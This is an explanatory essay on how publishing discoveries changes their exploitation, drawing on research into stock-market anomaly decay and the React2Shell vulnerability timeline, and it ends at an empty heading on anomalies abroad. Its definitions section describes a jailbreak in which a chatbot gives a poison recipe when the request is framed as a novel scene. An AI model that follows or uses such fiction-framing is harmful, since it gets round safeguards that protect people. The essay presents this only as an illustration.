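# How publishing a discovery changes its exploitation, with lessons for AI capability disclosure

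## What it means to exploit a discovery and to publish it

Some discoveries are worth money or power to whoever acts on them. Examples include a pattern that predicts share prices, a flaw in widely used software, and a way of getting an AI system to do something nobody knew it could do. Publishing such a discovery lets more people act on it, which changes how much each of them gains and how much everyone else loses. Financial economists have measured this change for dozens of stock-market patterns. Computer security specialists have long argued about it, because attackers also read security warnings. AI laboratories face a similar question about publication whenever they learn something new about what their models can do.

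### A trading pattern and a software flaw

A company's reported profit consists partly of cash and partly of accruals, which are sums it has booked but not yet received or paid. In 1996 the accounting researcher Richard Sloan found that shares in US companies with low accruals went on to do better than shares in those with high accruals, so an investor could profit by buying the former and betting against the latter. Green, Hand and Soliman found in *Going, Going, Gone?* (2011) that the trade no longer made money reliably. They traced part of the decline to hedge funds putting more and more capital into it.

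On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a popular software library for building websites, published a security advisory. According to React (2025), an attacker could run any code on an affected server, without a password, by sending it a specially made web request. The developers released a corrected version the same day and urged everyone to upgrade at once, but each server remained vulnerable until its owner installed it. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that within hours of the advisory the company, which filters traffic for many websites, saw people scanning the internet for vulnerable servers and trying to break in.

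After Sloan's paper, then, each person using the discovery came to earn less from it. After the React advisory, attacks multiplied.

### The basic terms

Sloan's pattern is an *anomaly*, a measurable trait of companies that has predicted stock returns in a way standard theory does not explain. Economists measure an anomaly by its *long-short return*, the return from ranking companies by the trait, buying the shares predicted to do well and selling short those predicted to do badly. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. If low-accrual shares rise by 1.0 per cent in a month and high-accrual shares by 0.4 per cent, the long-short return is 0.6 per cent. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, calculated this return for 97 traits, in most cases buying the fifth of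 companies with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

If a study uses prices from 1970 to 1990, the trade's return in those years is *in-sample* and its return from 1991 onwards is *out-of-sample*. Economists separate the two because a researcher who tries enough traits will find some that fit the old data by luck, which does not carry over to new data. *Post-publication decay* is the fall from the in-sample return to the return after publication, which McLean and Pontiff put at 58 per cent on average. One possible cause is *arbitrage*, which means trading against a mispricing. When investors buy an underpriced share to profit from it, they push its price up and shrink the mispricing.

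A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what it should not. The React vulnerability was in how the library decoded incoming requests. An *exploit* is a working way to use a vulnerability, in this case the text of a single request. The verb has a wider meaning, so an investor who trades on an anomaly also exploits it. A *patch* is a software change that removes the flaw, such as the one in React version 19.2.1. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has published a fix or warning. The React flaw would have been a zero-day if someone had used it to break into servers on 30 November, but the attempts that Cloudflare recorded began after the advisory.

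In AI, a *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should make it refuse. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a poison but give the recipe when asked to write a scene in a novel where a chemist explains it. A *capability* is a task an AI system can do when used in some feasible way. If a model gets a long calculation right when it can work in steps, it has that capability even if it gets the calculation wrong when it has to answer at once. So people can use a model for months before anyone discovers one of its capabilities.

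### Five dates that "publication" runs together

Someone makes a discovery, the news circulates privately, and then somebody announces it in public. At some point a method others can use becomes available, and eventually many people adopt it. These five events can happen within a week or over decades, and "publication" may refer to almost any of them after the first.

The React flaw went from private report to signs of wide exploitation in about a week. Lachlan Davidson, who found it, reported it on 29 November 2025 to Meta, the company behind React. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the developers had a fix and were working with hosting companies to protect customers before the flaw became public. The announcement on 3 December included the patch but left out the technical details. According to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a real exploit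 written by someone else began to circulate about 30 hours later, and Davidson published his own several hours after that. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) dates the signs of wide exploitation to 5 December. By then Metasploit, a toolkit for running ready-made exploits, had a module for the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added it to its list of flaws under attack.

The private stage followed *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. An *embargo* is the period during which the people who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure as the usual practice today, but there are older alternatives. In full disclosure, the finder publishes immediately, possibly without warning the maker.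 In direct disclosure, the finder and maker deal with the flaw between themselves, and the public may never hear of it.

Finance moves far more slowly. For the anomalies that McLean and Pontiff studied, an average of 56 months passed between the end of a study's data and the journal's cover date. The average falls to 44 months if they count to the paper's first appearance on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, where that came earlier. Researchers give talks about their results during this time, as McLean explained in Advisor Perspectives' *Can Investors Profit Using Academic Research* (2014). A paper usually announces a result and describes the method together, though McLean and Pontiff sometimes had to approximate because authors had left out details of their calculations. Investors may take years to start using the method. McLean and Pontiff call the publication date "only a proxy"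 for when market participants learn of a predictor.

Even the year a discovery was announced can be uncertain. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability? (Digest Summary)* (Wiggins, 2016) uses the example of momentum, the tendency of rising prices to keep rising. Alfred Cowles and Herbert Jones captured elements of it in a 1937 paper, and the well-known article "Time Series Momentum" came out in 2012. Wiggins asks which of the two made momentum "known", and suspects that many such patterns are open secrets.

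Publication can be hard to date in software too. In about 86 per cent of the vulnerabilities sampled in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came out before the disclosure. An attacker who compares the old code with the new can sometimes work out the flaw before it is officially announced. The date of the first usable method is also uncertain. In the first day after the React advisory, Davidson warned that many of the supposed exploits in circulation were not genuine. They worked only on sites whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors. The first file labelled "exploit" would therefore have given too early a date.

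Records of the attacks are even worse. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) compiles public evidence on 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities. It gives an exploitation date for nearly all of them, but in 2,401 cases that date is only the day a catalogue of exploited flaws listed the vulnerability. Over a thousand of the dates are days when the maintainers of a catalogue or database entered a backlog in bulk, and those attacks had begun earlier, often by years. None of the 3,758 records includes the date when the finder told the maker about the flaw.

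### How the choice of date changes the result

*Time to exploit* is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to the first known attack that uses it. For React, it was a matter of hours from the advisory to Cloudflare's first sightings, or four days if counted from Davidson's private report. Counting from the first genuine public exploit gives roughly minus one day, since attempts were already under way when that exploit appeared. Counting from the advisory to CISA's listing gives two days.

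In finance, the choice of publication date can reverse the conclusion about whether a pattern survived publication. David Lucca and Emanuel Moench found that between September 1994 and March 2011 US shares rose by an average of 0.49 per cent in the 24 hours before scheduled announcements of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Their paper circulated as a working paper from 2011 and reached print in February 2015, according to R-bloggers' *Update on The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*. *The Disappearing Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift* (Kurov, Wolfe and Gilbert, 2020) followed the pattern to the end of 2019, using a slightly longer window. The average rise before announcements accompanied by a press conference was about 0.44 per cent from April 2011 to December 2015 and 0.09 per cent from 2016 to 2019.

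Publication seems to have had almost no effect for more than four years if it is dated to the 2011 working paper, but the pattern collapsed within a year of the paper's appearance in print in 2015, as one would expect if readers had traded on it. Kurov and colleagues doubt that publication was responsible, because the rise persisted for years after the original data ended, and they suggest calmer markets as the cause instead. But their argument rests on the meetings with press conferences. Before meetings without them, the rise was close to zero from 2011 on, which would fit the idea that readers of the working paper had acted on it. With 20 press-conference meetings in each period, I don't expect the data to settle whether publication was responsible.

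### Gain, volume and harm

"Exploitation went up" can mean that each exploiter gained more, that people exploited the discovery more in total, or that the exploitation did more damage. One of these can rise while another falls. Suppose ten attackers know of a flaw and each makes $1,000 from it. After publication, a hundred know of it and each makes $200. Each attacker's gain has fallen by 80 per cent, but total takings have doubled to $20,000. The harm may have grown even faster than the takings, because a victim has to clean up a machine whether or not the intruder made any money.

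McLean and Pontiff found that the gain from exploiting stock-market anomalies fell after publication while the volume of trading rose. The long-short return declined, but trading volume in the shares concerned went up, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares that the anomaly predicts will do poorly. Harm is hard to find in this case. Investors on the other side of the trade lose something, but arbitrage also brings prices closer to what companies are worth, which most economists count as a benefit.

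*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) models phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to collect passwords. If E is the total hours phishers put in and H(E) is the money they take, the average phisher earns H(E)/E an hour. Newcomers keep arriving as long as that exceeds a, the amount an hour would earn elsewhere, and they stop when H(E)/E = a. Press stories of easy money draw in recruits, so effort rises and the average take falls. In the model, total takings eventually fall too, because phishers cannot steal the same dollar twice. "Total exploitation" can therefore mean either attempts or takings, and a surge in attempts can be a sign of low returns. Herley and Florêncio still do not recommend encouraging more people to phish, because they think the damage to trust in email and online commerce outweighs the stolen money.

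How much the harm from a crime exceeds the criminal's gain depends partly on which costs one counts. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separates the direct costs of each type of crime from its indirect costs and the costs of defence. Levi, a co-author, gives the example of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on keeping spam out.

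JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) reconstructs the history of a Japanese web server that shows all three quantities. Two days after the React advisory, an intruder installed a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency. More miners followed over the next two days. They shared one processor, so each new miner presumably left less for the rest. Meanwhile, the volume of exploitation grew, as several groups of attackers got in and suspicious requests arrived from more than 100 addresses. The harm had little to do with mining income, because intruders also installed hidden means of getting back in later, and one replaced the site's public page with a warning, in four languages, to patch the flaw. The owner learned of the break-in only when a visitor reported that page.

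Publishing a method can also change who tries to exploit it. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, saw attackers trying React exploits that did not work properly, and observed that such code lets less sophisticated actors take part. Their expected gain may be close to zero, but they add to the number of attacks, and their failed attempts fill server logs with noise that can hide a more skilled intruder.

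### What would have happened otherwise

None of these measurements shows by itself what publication did. For that one needs a comparison with the same discovery, over the same period, had it stayed unpublished. If Y is any of the quantities above, the effect of publication at time t is

effect(t) = Y(t, if published) − Y(t, if unpublished).

Nobody can observe what happens to the same discovery both with and without publication. Comparing outcomes before and after publication isolates its effect only if nothing else would have changed. An anomaly's return might have fallen anyway because the original finding was partly due to luck, trading became cheaper, or other investors spotted the pattern themselves. McLean and Pontiff use the months between the end of a study's data and its publication to approximate what would have happened without publication. The approximation is imperfect, since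 some traders will have heard the talks or read the working paper.

For a software flaw, the before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence of publication's effect than it seems. Attempts on React servers began within hours of the advisory, Cloudflare's filters had registered 582 million hits by 11 December, and the advisory surely set off most of them. But if the developers had said nothing, the flaw would still have existed, server owners would have had less reason to upgrade, and anyone else who found it could have used it quietly for as long as it lasted. Whether publication raised or lowered the harm depends on how likely such quiet use was, and on whether one counts the damage over a week or over several years.

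The effect of publishing also depends on which publication we mean. The developers could have released the patch without explaining it. Davidson could have withheld his exploit, and he did so for a time to let people patch. When he released it, somebody else's had been circulating for hours, so his decision should be compared with a world in which attackers already had a working method. The advisory may have changed a great deal, while his exploit may have changed little because it came two days later.

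## How much a published stock-market anomaly loses

The 58 per cent fall that McLean and Pontiff found has two possible causes. Investors may have traded the profit away, and luck may have inflated the original results. McLean and Pontiff designed their study to separate the two effects.

### Three periods for each predictor

McLean and Pontiff took their 97 predictors from 80 studies in peer-reviewed finance, accounting and economics journals. They included a predictor only if the original study had found it statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and an outsider could calculate it from public data. The predictors range from simple measures of past prices to unexpected increases in research spending.

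Some of the 97 predictors are approximations. One original study found that shares did badly after the rating agency Moody's downgraded the company, but McLean and Pontiff's database lacked Moody's ratings, so they used Standard & Poor's downgrades instead. In 12 cases, their version of the predictor was weak even in the years the original study covered, but leaving those 12 out barely changes the results.

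They then split each predictor's history at the end of the original sample and at the publication date. On average, the original sample lasted 323 months, the period between the two dates lasted 56 months, and the data after publication, which ended in 2013, covered 156 months. In the middle period, luck in the original sample should no longer have inflated returns, and most investors had not yet seen the paper.

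### The regression and its benchmarks

McLean and Pontiff estimated the following equation:

R(i,t) = α(i) + β₁ · S(i,t) + β₂ · P(i,t) + e(i,t)

R(i,t) is the long-short return of predictor i in month t. S equals 1 in the months after the sample but before publication, P equals 1 after publication, and each is 0 otherwise. The term α(i) gives every predictor its own starting level, so the coefficients on S and P measure changes from each predictor's own in-sample return. The term e is the part of the return that the equation doesn't explain.

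That level averaged 0.582 per cent a month, or 58.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The table compares the coefficients predicted by three extreme theories with the actual estimates, all in basis points a month.

| | β₁ (before publication) | β₂ (after publication) |
|---|---|---|
| The original returns were pure luck | −58.2 | −58.2 |
| They were pure mispricing, and readers of the paper corrected all of it | about 0 | −58.2 |
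| There was no luck, and publication changed nobody's trading | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | −15.0 | −33.7 |

Dividing the estimates by 58.2 gives a fall of 26 per cent before publication and 58 per cent after it. McLean and Pontiff estimate the effect of publication as the difference, 32 percentage points.

They call the 26 per cent an upper bound on statistical bias (luck and anything else in the research that overstates a result), because trading by early readers also lowers the return in those months. If bias accounted for 16 of the 26 points and early readers for the other 10, spreading the finding would have lowered the anomaly's return by 42 points in all. The 32 points are therefore a lower bound on the effect of spreading the finding, assuming that nothing else was lowering returns at the same time. Later researchers dispute that assumption.

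The percentages are less precise than they look. The standard error on the pre-publication fall is 7.7 basis points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly zero to 30 basis points, or none to about half of the original return. The range for the post-publication fall is about 16 to 51 basis points, or 28 to 88 per cent of the original return. Although that range is wide, McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypotheses that returns did not decay at all after publication and that they decayed to nothing.

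Simple averages give slightly different percentages. The mean return was 40.2 basis points between sample and publication and 26.4 afterwards, which is 31 and 55 per cent below the in-sample mean. The fall attributed to publication is therefore 24 percentage points, compared with 32 in the regression. The estimates differ because the regression pools all the monthly returns, which gives more weight to predictors with long records, while the simple averages count every predictor equally.

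The estimated loss depends on the choice of predictors and methods. In a May 2013 draft, McLean and Pontiff started with 82 predictors, dropped the ten they could not replicate, and estimated that returns were 10 per cent lower after the original sample ended but before publication, and 35 per cent lower after publication. The draft and the later version both found that returns fall further after publication, but they differed on the size of the fall.

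### When the return disappears

McLean and Pontiff also estimated the change for shorter periods.

| Period | Change from in-sample return, basis points a month | Share of the return lost |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months after the sample | about 0 | about 0% |
| Remaining months before publication | a fall of more than 20 | over a third |
| First two years after publication | about the same | over a third |
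| Third year | −40.8 | 70% |
| Fourth year | −43.3 | 74% |
| Fifth year | −20.5 | 35% |
| All later years | −33.9 | 58% |

Each yearly figure is based on few months of data, so the apparent recovery in the fifth year is probably noise. Overall, the anomalies weaken slowly, with the largest losses coming two or more years after journal publication.

The zero in the first row shows that the fall before publication came a year after the new data began. If it were all luck, it should have shown up immediately. The delay fits better with traders learning of the result from talks and early drafts, in which case 26 per cent overstates the effect of luck. The estimates are so noisy that this is only a hint.

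Individual anomalies can behave very differently from the average. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman published a famous paper on momentum in 1993, and in 2001 they found that momentum returns had risen since the paper's publication.

A more serious worry is that all anomalies may have been shrinking regardless of publication. Trading became cheaper over these decades, hedge funds multiplied, and an earlier study of 12 anomalies found lower returns after 1993. When McLean and Pontiff added a steady time trend and a break at 1993 to their equation, they estimated a post-publication fall of 36.2 basis points, slightly larger than their estimate without those controls.

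Their stricter check compares anomalies within the same month. In any month of 2000, for example, only some of the 97 predictors had been published. Subtracting each month's average return across all the predictors, a method called time fixed effects, removes anything that affected them all equally, such as cheaper trading. The post-publication fall was still 31.0 basis points, or 53 per cent of the in-sample return.

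However, the same check raises the pre-publication fall to 17.9 basis points. The part credited to publication, which is the post-publication fall minus the pre-publication fall, shrinks from 18.7 to 13.1 basis points, or from 32 to about 23 per cent of the original return.

### Signs that traders learned from the papers

Trading volume also suggests that investors acted on the papers. After allowing for the general growth of trading, McLean and Pontiff found that volume in the shares a predictor selects was about 9 per cent above its in-sample level after the sample ended but before publication, and about 19 per cent above it after publication. The early rise is further evidence that some people acted on the results before publication.

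Short interest, the proportion of a company's shares that investors have sold short, also changed after publication. During the original study's sample period, it was 0.14 percentage points higher for the shares a predictor disfavours than for those it favours. After publication the gap grew by 0.32 points to about 0.46, which is large beside the median company's short interest of 0.77 per cent. But short selling grew across the market in these years, and if all short interest triples, the gap triples too. McLean and Pontiff did not include time fixed effects in this regression, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with publication.

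After publication, predictors also began to move with other published predictors rather than unpublished ones. Before publication, a predictor's return rose by about 0.75 percentage points when the average return on other unpublished predictors rose by one point, and it had no relation to the returns on published ones. After publication, the link to unpublished predictors fell to 0.07 and the link to published ones rose to about 0.64. Luck in the original data would not explain this change. McLean and Pontiff suggest that unpublished anomalies move together because the same swings in investors' mood cause them, and that published anomalies move together because the same funds trade them, so money flowing into or out of those funds affects them all at once.

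Anomalies with larger in-sample returns also lost more after publication. The fall was close to 55 per cent of the in-sample return, so a predictor that had earned 100 basis points a month lost about 55, and one that had earned 30 lost about 17. Arbitrage could explain this, since traders would go for the biggest profits first. But luck could also explain it, since a return inflated by luck looks large in the original study and falls further afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

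### Why arbitrage leaves something behind

A return of about 24 basis points a month, or nearly 3 per cent a year, remained after publication. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) lists the usual explanations: the return may compensate investors for risk, trading costs may use up most of it, or frictions may keep investors from trading it away.

Trading costs remove much of an anomaly's return. McLean and Pontiff measured returns before any costs. Chen and Velikov (2023) accounted for the gap between buying and selling prices, decay after publication, and changes in trading technology since the early 2000s. They estimated that the average anomaly among 204 had an expected return of 4 basis points a month, and that even the strongest earned at most 10 after correcting for data mining.

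Short sellers pay a fee to borrow shares. Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet (2025), in *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs*, found that 162 anomalies earned an average of 14 basis points a month before these fees and lost an average of 1 basis point after them. The profits came from the shares sold short, and they disappeared even before fees when Muravyev and colleagues excluded the 12 per cent of observations with high borrowing fees. An outsider who trades on a typical published anomaly can therefore expect to make almost nothing, even though the mispricing is still visible in the data.

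Arbitrage is also risky, though textbook definitions leave this out. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) give the example of two identical contracts for German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the cheaper contract, sells the more expensive one and puts down 6,500 marks as security. The prices must eventually meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader immediately owes the exchange another 5,000 marks, and a trader who cannot pay has to close the position at a loss before the prices meet.

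Most arbitrageurs also manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund starts with F₁, invests D₁ of it in an underpriced asset and sees the price move from p₁ to p₂. The money it then has to manage is

F₂ = F₁ − a · D₁ · (1 − p₂/p₁),

where a measures how strongly clients react. If a = 1, they leave their money where it is and the fund loses only what the market took. Suppose instead that a = 3, and that a fund has put all of its 100 million into an asset whose price drops by 10 per cent. Its holding is now worth 90 million, but F₂ is 70 million, so clients withdraw 20 million and the fund has to sell. The asset has become a better bargain just when the fund is dumping it. Fear of this makes managers hold back from the start.

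Shleifer and Vishny give the example of American commercial bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that specialise in cheap shares bought bank shares as they fell. Prices kept falling, the funds lost most of the money they managed, and their forced sales pushed prices down further. The shares then did very well, but many of those funds had not lasted long enough to profit.

In Shleifer and Vishny's account, arbitrageurs specialise in a few assets, so they worry even about *idiosyncratic risk*, the swings in a share's price that are unrelated to the wider market and that a diversified investor could ignore. A mispricing can therefore last if the returns from betting against it are volatile enough. Shleifer and Vishny also expected investors to act on a well-publicised anomaly only after a long delay, which fits the slow decline in returns that McLean and Pontiff later measured.

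The US Regulation SHO pilot programme offers more direct evidence. It relaxed restrictions on short selling for some companies. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, found that 11 well-known anomalies weakened among those companies during the pilot. Because the companies were chosen almost at random, the easier short selling was probably the cause.

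McLean and Pontiff compared whole anomalies instead. They ranked all US shares from 0 to 1 on traits that make arbitrage expensive, then averaged the ranks of the shares each predictor selects. After publication, a predictor whose shares averaged 0.1 higher on idiosyncratic risk earned about 20 basis points a month more. Predictors that relied on large, heavily traded companies earned less. But most of these gaps were about as wide before publication. The fall in returns after publication clearly depended on the cost of arbitrage only when trading volume was the measure. These results are good evidence that arbitrage costs help mispricings persist, but much weaker evidence that publication set off the trading.

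### Whether a reward for risk survives publicity

All this assumes that anomalies are pricing mistakes, but some may be fair compensation for risk. Cochrane (1999), in *Portfolio advice for a multifactor world*, describes the stock market as a kind of insurance. Someone who owns a small steel company does not want shares that will collapse in the same recession that hurts the business, and will give up some return to avoid them. Investors with less to fear from a recession can hold those shares and collect the extra return as a premium.

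Publishing a pattern should change little if the higher return compensates for risk. The steel owner who reads about the return still does not want the risk, so the return persists. But if a high return carries no extra risk and costs little to collect, everyone who hears about it should want it, and it should soon vanish. By this argument, the fall after publication is evidence of mispricing, at least for the part of the return that disappeared, and McLean and Pontiff interpret it that way.

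Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested the argument. They read the original papers behind 199 predictors and recorded how each paper explained its finding. Only 18 per cent of the predictors had an explanation based on risk. One such explanation is that companies with a lot of property suffer more in bad times and so must offer investors a higher return. Another 59 per cent had an explanation based on mispricing, and the rest had no clear explanation of either kind.

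Returns on the risk-based predictors fell by about 71 per cent after the original samples ended, against about 42 per cent for the others. The risk-based returns should have fallen least if Cochrane's argument holds and the papers labelled their findings correctly. With only 36 risk-based predictors, the difference between the groups is barely significant, but Chen and colleagues could firmly reject the hypothesis that the risk-based returns had not fallen at all. They conclude that what journals publish as risk is either mispricing or risk that does not last.

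Cochrane's article suggests that some declines may not be corrected mistakes, because some premiums might come from risks that few investors were in a position to hold. His example is the catastrophe bond, which pays a high return unless a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. When only a handful of insurers carry that risk, they demand a high return for it. Once funds package the bonds for ordinary investors, each investor holds a little of the risk, prices rise and the extra return shrinks.

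Cochrane suggests that the same thing happened to the shares of small companies. Researchers reported their high returns in about 1979, when most funds did not hold them and private investors could hardly trade them without losing the extra return to trading costs. Funds specialising in small companies followed, and the returns seem to have fallen. On this account, investors had priced the shares reasonably all along, and publicity lowered the return by bringing in more people to share the risk.

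## Whether publication causes the loss

If corrected mistakes or shared risk explain the fall in returns, investors must have heard of the anomaly and acted on it. But returns could also have fallen even if no investor had read the research. Luck may have inflated the original result, which happens when researchers search old data until something fits, a practice called *overfitting*. Or trading may have become so cheap that investors eliminated many mispricings at once, including some that no journal had described.

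Each explanation predicts something different.

| | Luck | Readers traded on the paper | Trading became cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the return falls | As soon as the original data end | When the paper circulates, so at a different date for each anomaly | At about the same date for every anomaly |
| Similar patterns that nobody published | They fall too, if researchers choose them the same way | They keep their returns | They fall too |
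| The same pattern in other countries | Weak from the start, with no later fall | Falls where readers can trade on it | Falls wherever trading became cheaper |

### How much of the original return was luck

Journals seldom publish predictors that don't work, and this alone can make measured returns fall after publication. Suppose many predictors each have a true return of 40 basis points a month, which researchers measure with a standard error of 20. If journals accept only those with measured returns above 40, the published predictors will have an average measured return of 56. In new data they will average 40, a drop of 29 per cent, even if nobody trades on them.

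Chen and Zimmermann's *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) estimates the size of this effect from the spread of published t-statistics. A t-statistic is a measured return divided by its standard error, and journal editors usually want a value of at least 2. If no predictor worked, almost all published values would lie just above 2, because a researcher would need about 16,000 attempts to get one value above 4 by chance. Of the 207 published predictors that Chen and Zimmermann recalculated, 74 had values above 4 and 26 had values above 6.

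Their simplest model assumes that the true returns of researchers' ideas, measured in standard errors, spread around zero with a standard deviation of σ. The best guess at a predictor's true t-statistic is then

(1 − 1/(1 + σ²)) × its measured t-statistic.

If σ is 0, the whole measured return is luck, and the best estimate of the true return is zero. The published results fit best when σ is about 3, which implies that a tenth of the typical measured return is luck. A predictor with a measured return of 60 basis points would then have a true return of about 54. Three research teams using more elaborate models put the share due to luck between 10 and 15 per cent. *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020) estimates it at 12.3 per cent for 156 published portfolios, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

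Chen and Zimmermann therefore attribute roughly 12 percentage points of the long-run fall of about 50 per cent to luck, and the other 38 to a real decline in the return an investor should expect. The timing of the fall supports them. An anomaly's return in one month barely predicts its return three months later, so a lucky streak should end within months of the end of the sample. The decline took much longer. The trailing three-year average return had fallen by about 25 per cent three years after the sample ended, 40 per cent after five years and 50 per cent after ten.

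Other economists think luck mattered far more. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that most findings in financial economics are likely false because so many published predictors fail very strict statistical tests, but a predictor can fail one and still be real. When Chen and Zimmermann simulated Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own model, luck made up 13 per cent of the average published result, and only about 6 per cent of published predictors had no true return at all. These low figures may not apply to other kinds of research. Among 21 variables that had seemed to forecast the whole stock market in real time, only 10 even pointed in the right direction when other researchers recalculated them.

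Publication cannot explain why an anomaly is weaker in data from before the original sample, because nobody could have traded on a paper that had not yet been written. According to *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018), Linnainmaa and Roberts studied 36 accounting anomalies and found that risk-adjusted returns were about 60 per cent lower both before and after the original sample period than during it. *What Drives Anomaly Decay?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that returns for a wider set of anomalies were 33 per cent lower before the original sample.

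Chen and Zimmermann reply that the market was different in those earlier years, which typically fall before 1963. Mispricing may depend on amateur investors and small, rarely traded shares, and the earlier market had fewer of both. This is plausible but hard to check. If luck's share were 60 per cent, though, returns should have fallen in the first year after the original samples, and McLean and Pontiff found no fall in that year. The backward test suggests that 12 per cent is a low estimate, but it doesn't show that luck is the main cause.

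Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, asked which anomalies lose the most. They rebuilt 72 of them and kept the 60 that performed reasonably well in the original years. Their measure was the Sharpe ratio, an average return divided by its volatility, and it fell by 43 per cent after publication. They then tried to predict each anomaly's loss from three things:

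- the year of publication;
- signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a result that depends on a handful of shares;
- signs that arbitrage would be easy, such as large companies and heavily traded shares.

Taken separately, publication year accounted for 30 per cent of the differences between anomalies, overfitting for 15 per cent and ease of arbitrage for 11 per cent. Publication year and overfitting together accounted for 45 per cent, and adding ease of arbitrage raised this only to 47 per cent.

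Publication year, the strongest predictor, fits every explanation, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that readers traded the profit away. For each later year of publication, an anomaly lost another 5 per cent of its original Sharpe ratio. Researchers may have had to search harder for new patterns as the obvious ones ran out, and hedge funds may have become quicker to act on new papers. Trading was also cheap throughout the period after publication for an anomaly published in 2005, but not for one published in 1985.

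The percentages also describe differences between anomalies, not the average loss. If readers had cut every anomaly by exactly 30 points, ease of arbitrage would explain none of the differences, even though readers had caused a large fall. So these results are consistent with an average luck share of 12 per cent. Falck and colleagues conclude that overfitting and arbitrage both contributed.

### Patterns that nobody published

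McLean and Pontiff studied only predictors that were eventually published in journals. Comparing these with patterns that were never published would help show what publication changes. Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of risk and mispricing appears above, used a computer to build such a control group.

They took about 240 items from company accounts, such as inventories, debt and sales, and combined them mechanically into 29,315 ratios and growth rates, without using theory to choose among them. For each published predictor, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 over the same years as the original study, which gave about 6,000 unpublished patterns to compare with each published one. They scaled all the returns to 100 in the original sample and tracked them afterwards.

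The published predictors kept 53 per cent of their returns and the unpublished patterns kept 51 per cent. If the unpublished patterns show what would have happened without a paper, the effect of having one was

(100 − 53) − (100 − 51) = −2 percentage points.

The published predictors lost slightly less than the other group, although readers trading on them should have made them lose more. The two groups also moved together, falling for about five years, levelling off for the next five and dipping again about 17 years after the sample ended.

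Luck alone probably does not explain why returns fell on the unpublished patterns, which came from a computer search through thousands of ratios. If it did, readers could still be the reason returns fell on the published ones. To see how patterns that are pure noise behave, Chen and colleagues sorted companies by the letters in their ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares on an exchange. The best of those patterns earned about zero afterwards. They also ran the ratio search as a researcher could have in 1980, using returns from 1963 to 1980. The 20 strongest types of ratio lost none of their original return, on average, between 1981 and 2004, but earned only about 40 per cent of it after 2004.

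The strongest ratios in the search also included growth in inventories, new borrowing and company investment, which economists wrote up in separate papers over the following decades. If each paper had caused its own decline in returns, the declines should have started at different times. In 1981–2004, trading on growth in inventories earned 22 per cent more than its original return, and afterwards it earned 72 per cent less. Growth in total assets followed a similar path. However, a decline that began near the end of those 24 years may not show in the average, so we cannot rule out an effect from papers published in the late 1990s.

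Chen and colleagues found a 42 per cent fall for published predictors without a risk-based explanation. The fall disappeared when they allowed for a separate drop after 2004, which came to 60 points. This second estimate of the publication effect is rough, with a margin of error that allows a fall of up to 28 points. Half of the predictors were published in 2006 or later, so the years after 2004 and the years after publication largely overlap.

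This is the most serious challenge to the claim that publication causes the loss, but there are three replies. The first is that publication may affect the control group too. A fund that reads Sloan's paper and sells high-accrual shares also pushes down the price of shares that rank badly on hundreds of related, unpublished ratios. The returns from trading on those ratios would then fall because of the paper, even though it doesn't mention them. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by dropping unpublished patterns whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with those of the matching published predictor, and the results barely changed. They also separated out patterns that resembled any earlier published predictor. The dissimilar patterns did not hold up better, as they should have if spillover from papers explained the match.

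A more promising reply is that traders can also search company accounts for profitable patterns. Hedge funds had the same data and faster computers, and they had no reason to publish what they found. Arbitrage could then have reduced published and unpublished profits alike. If so, arbitrage can still explain the decline, but publication explains less of it, because the profit would have shrunk even without the paper.

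Traders may also have learned a method from the papers. Once economists had shown in dozens of articles that ratios from company accounts predict returns, a fund could apply the idea to ratios that no article mentioned. Academic research would then have lowered returns on both published and unpublished ratios, and a comparison between the two would miss the effect. It is nearly impossible to measure because we can't observe how markets would have developed without the research.

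### The same anomalies abroad

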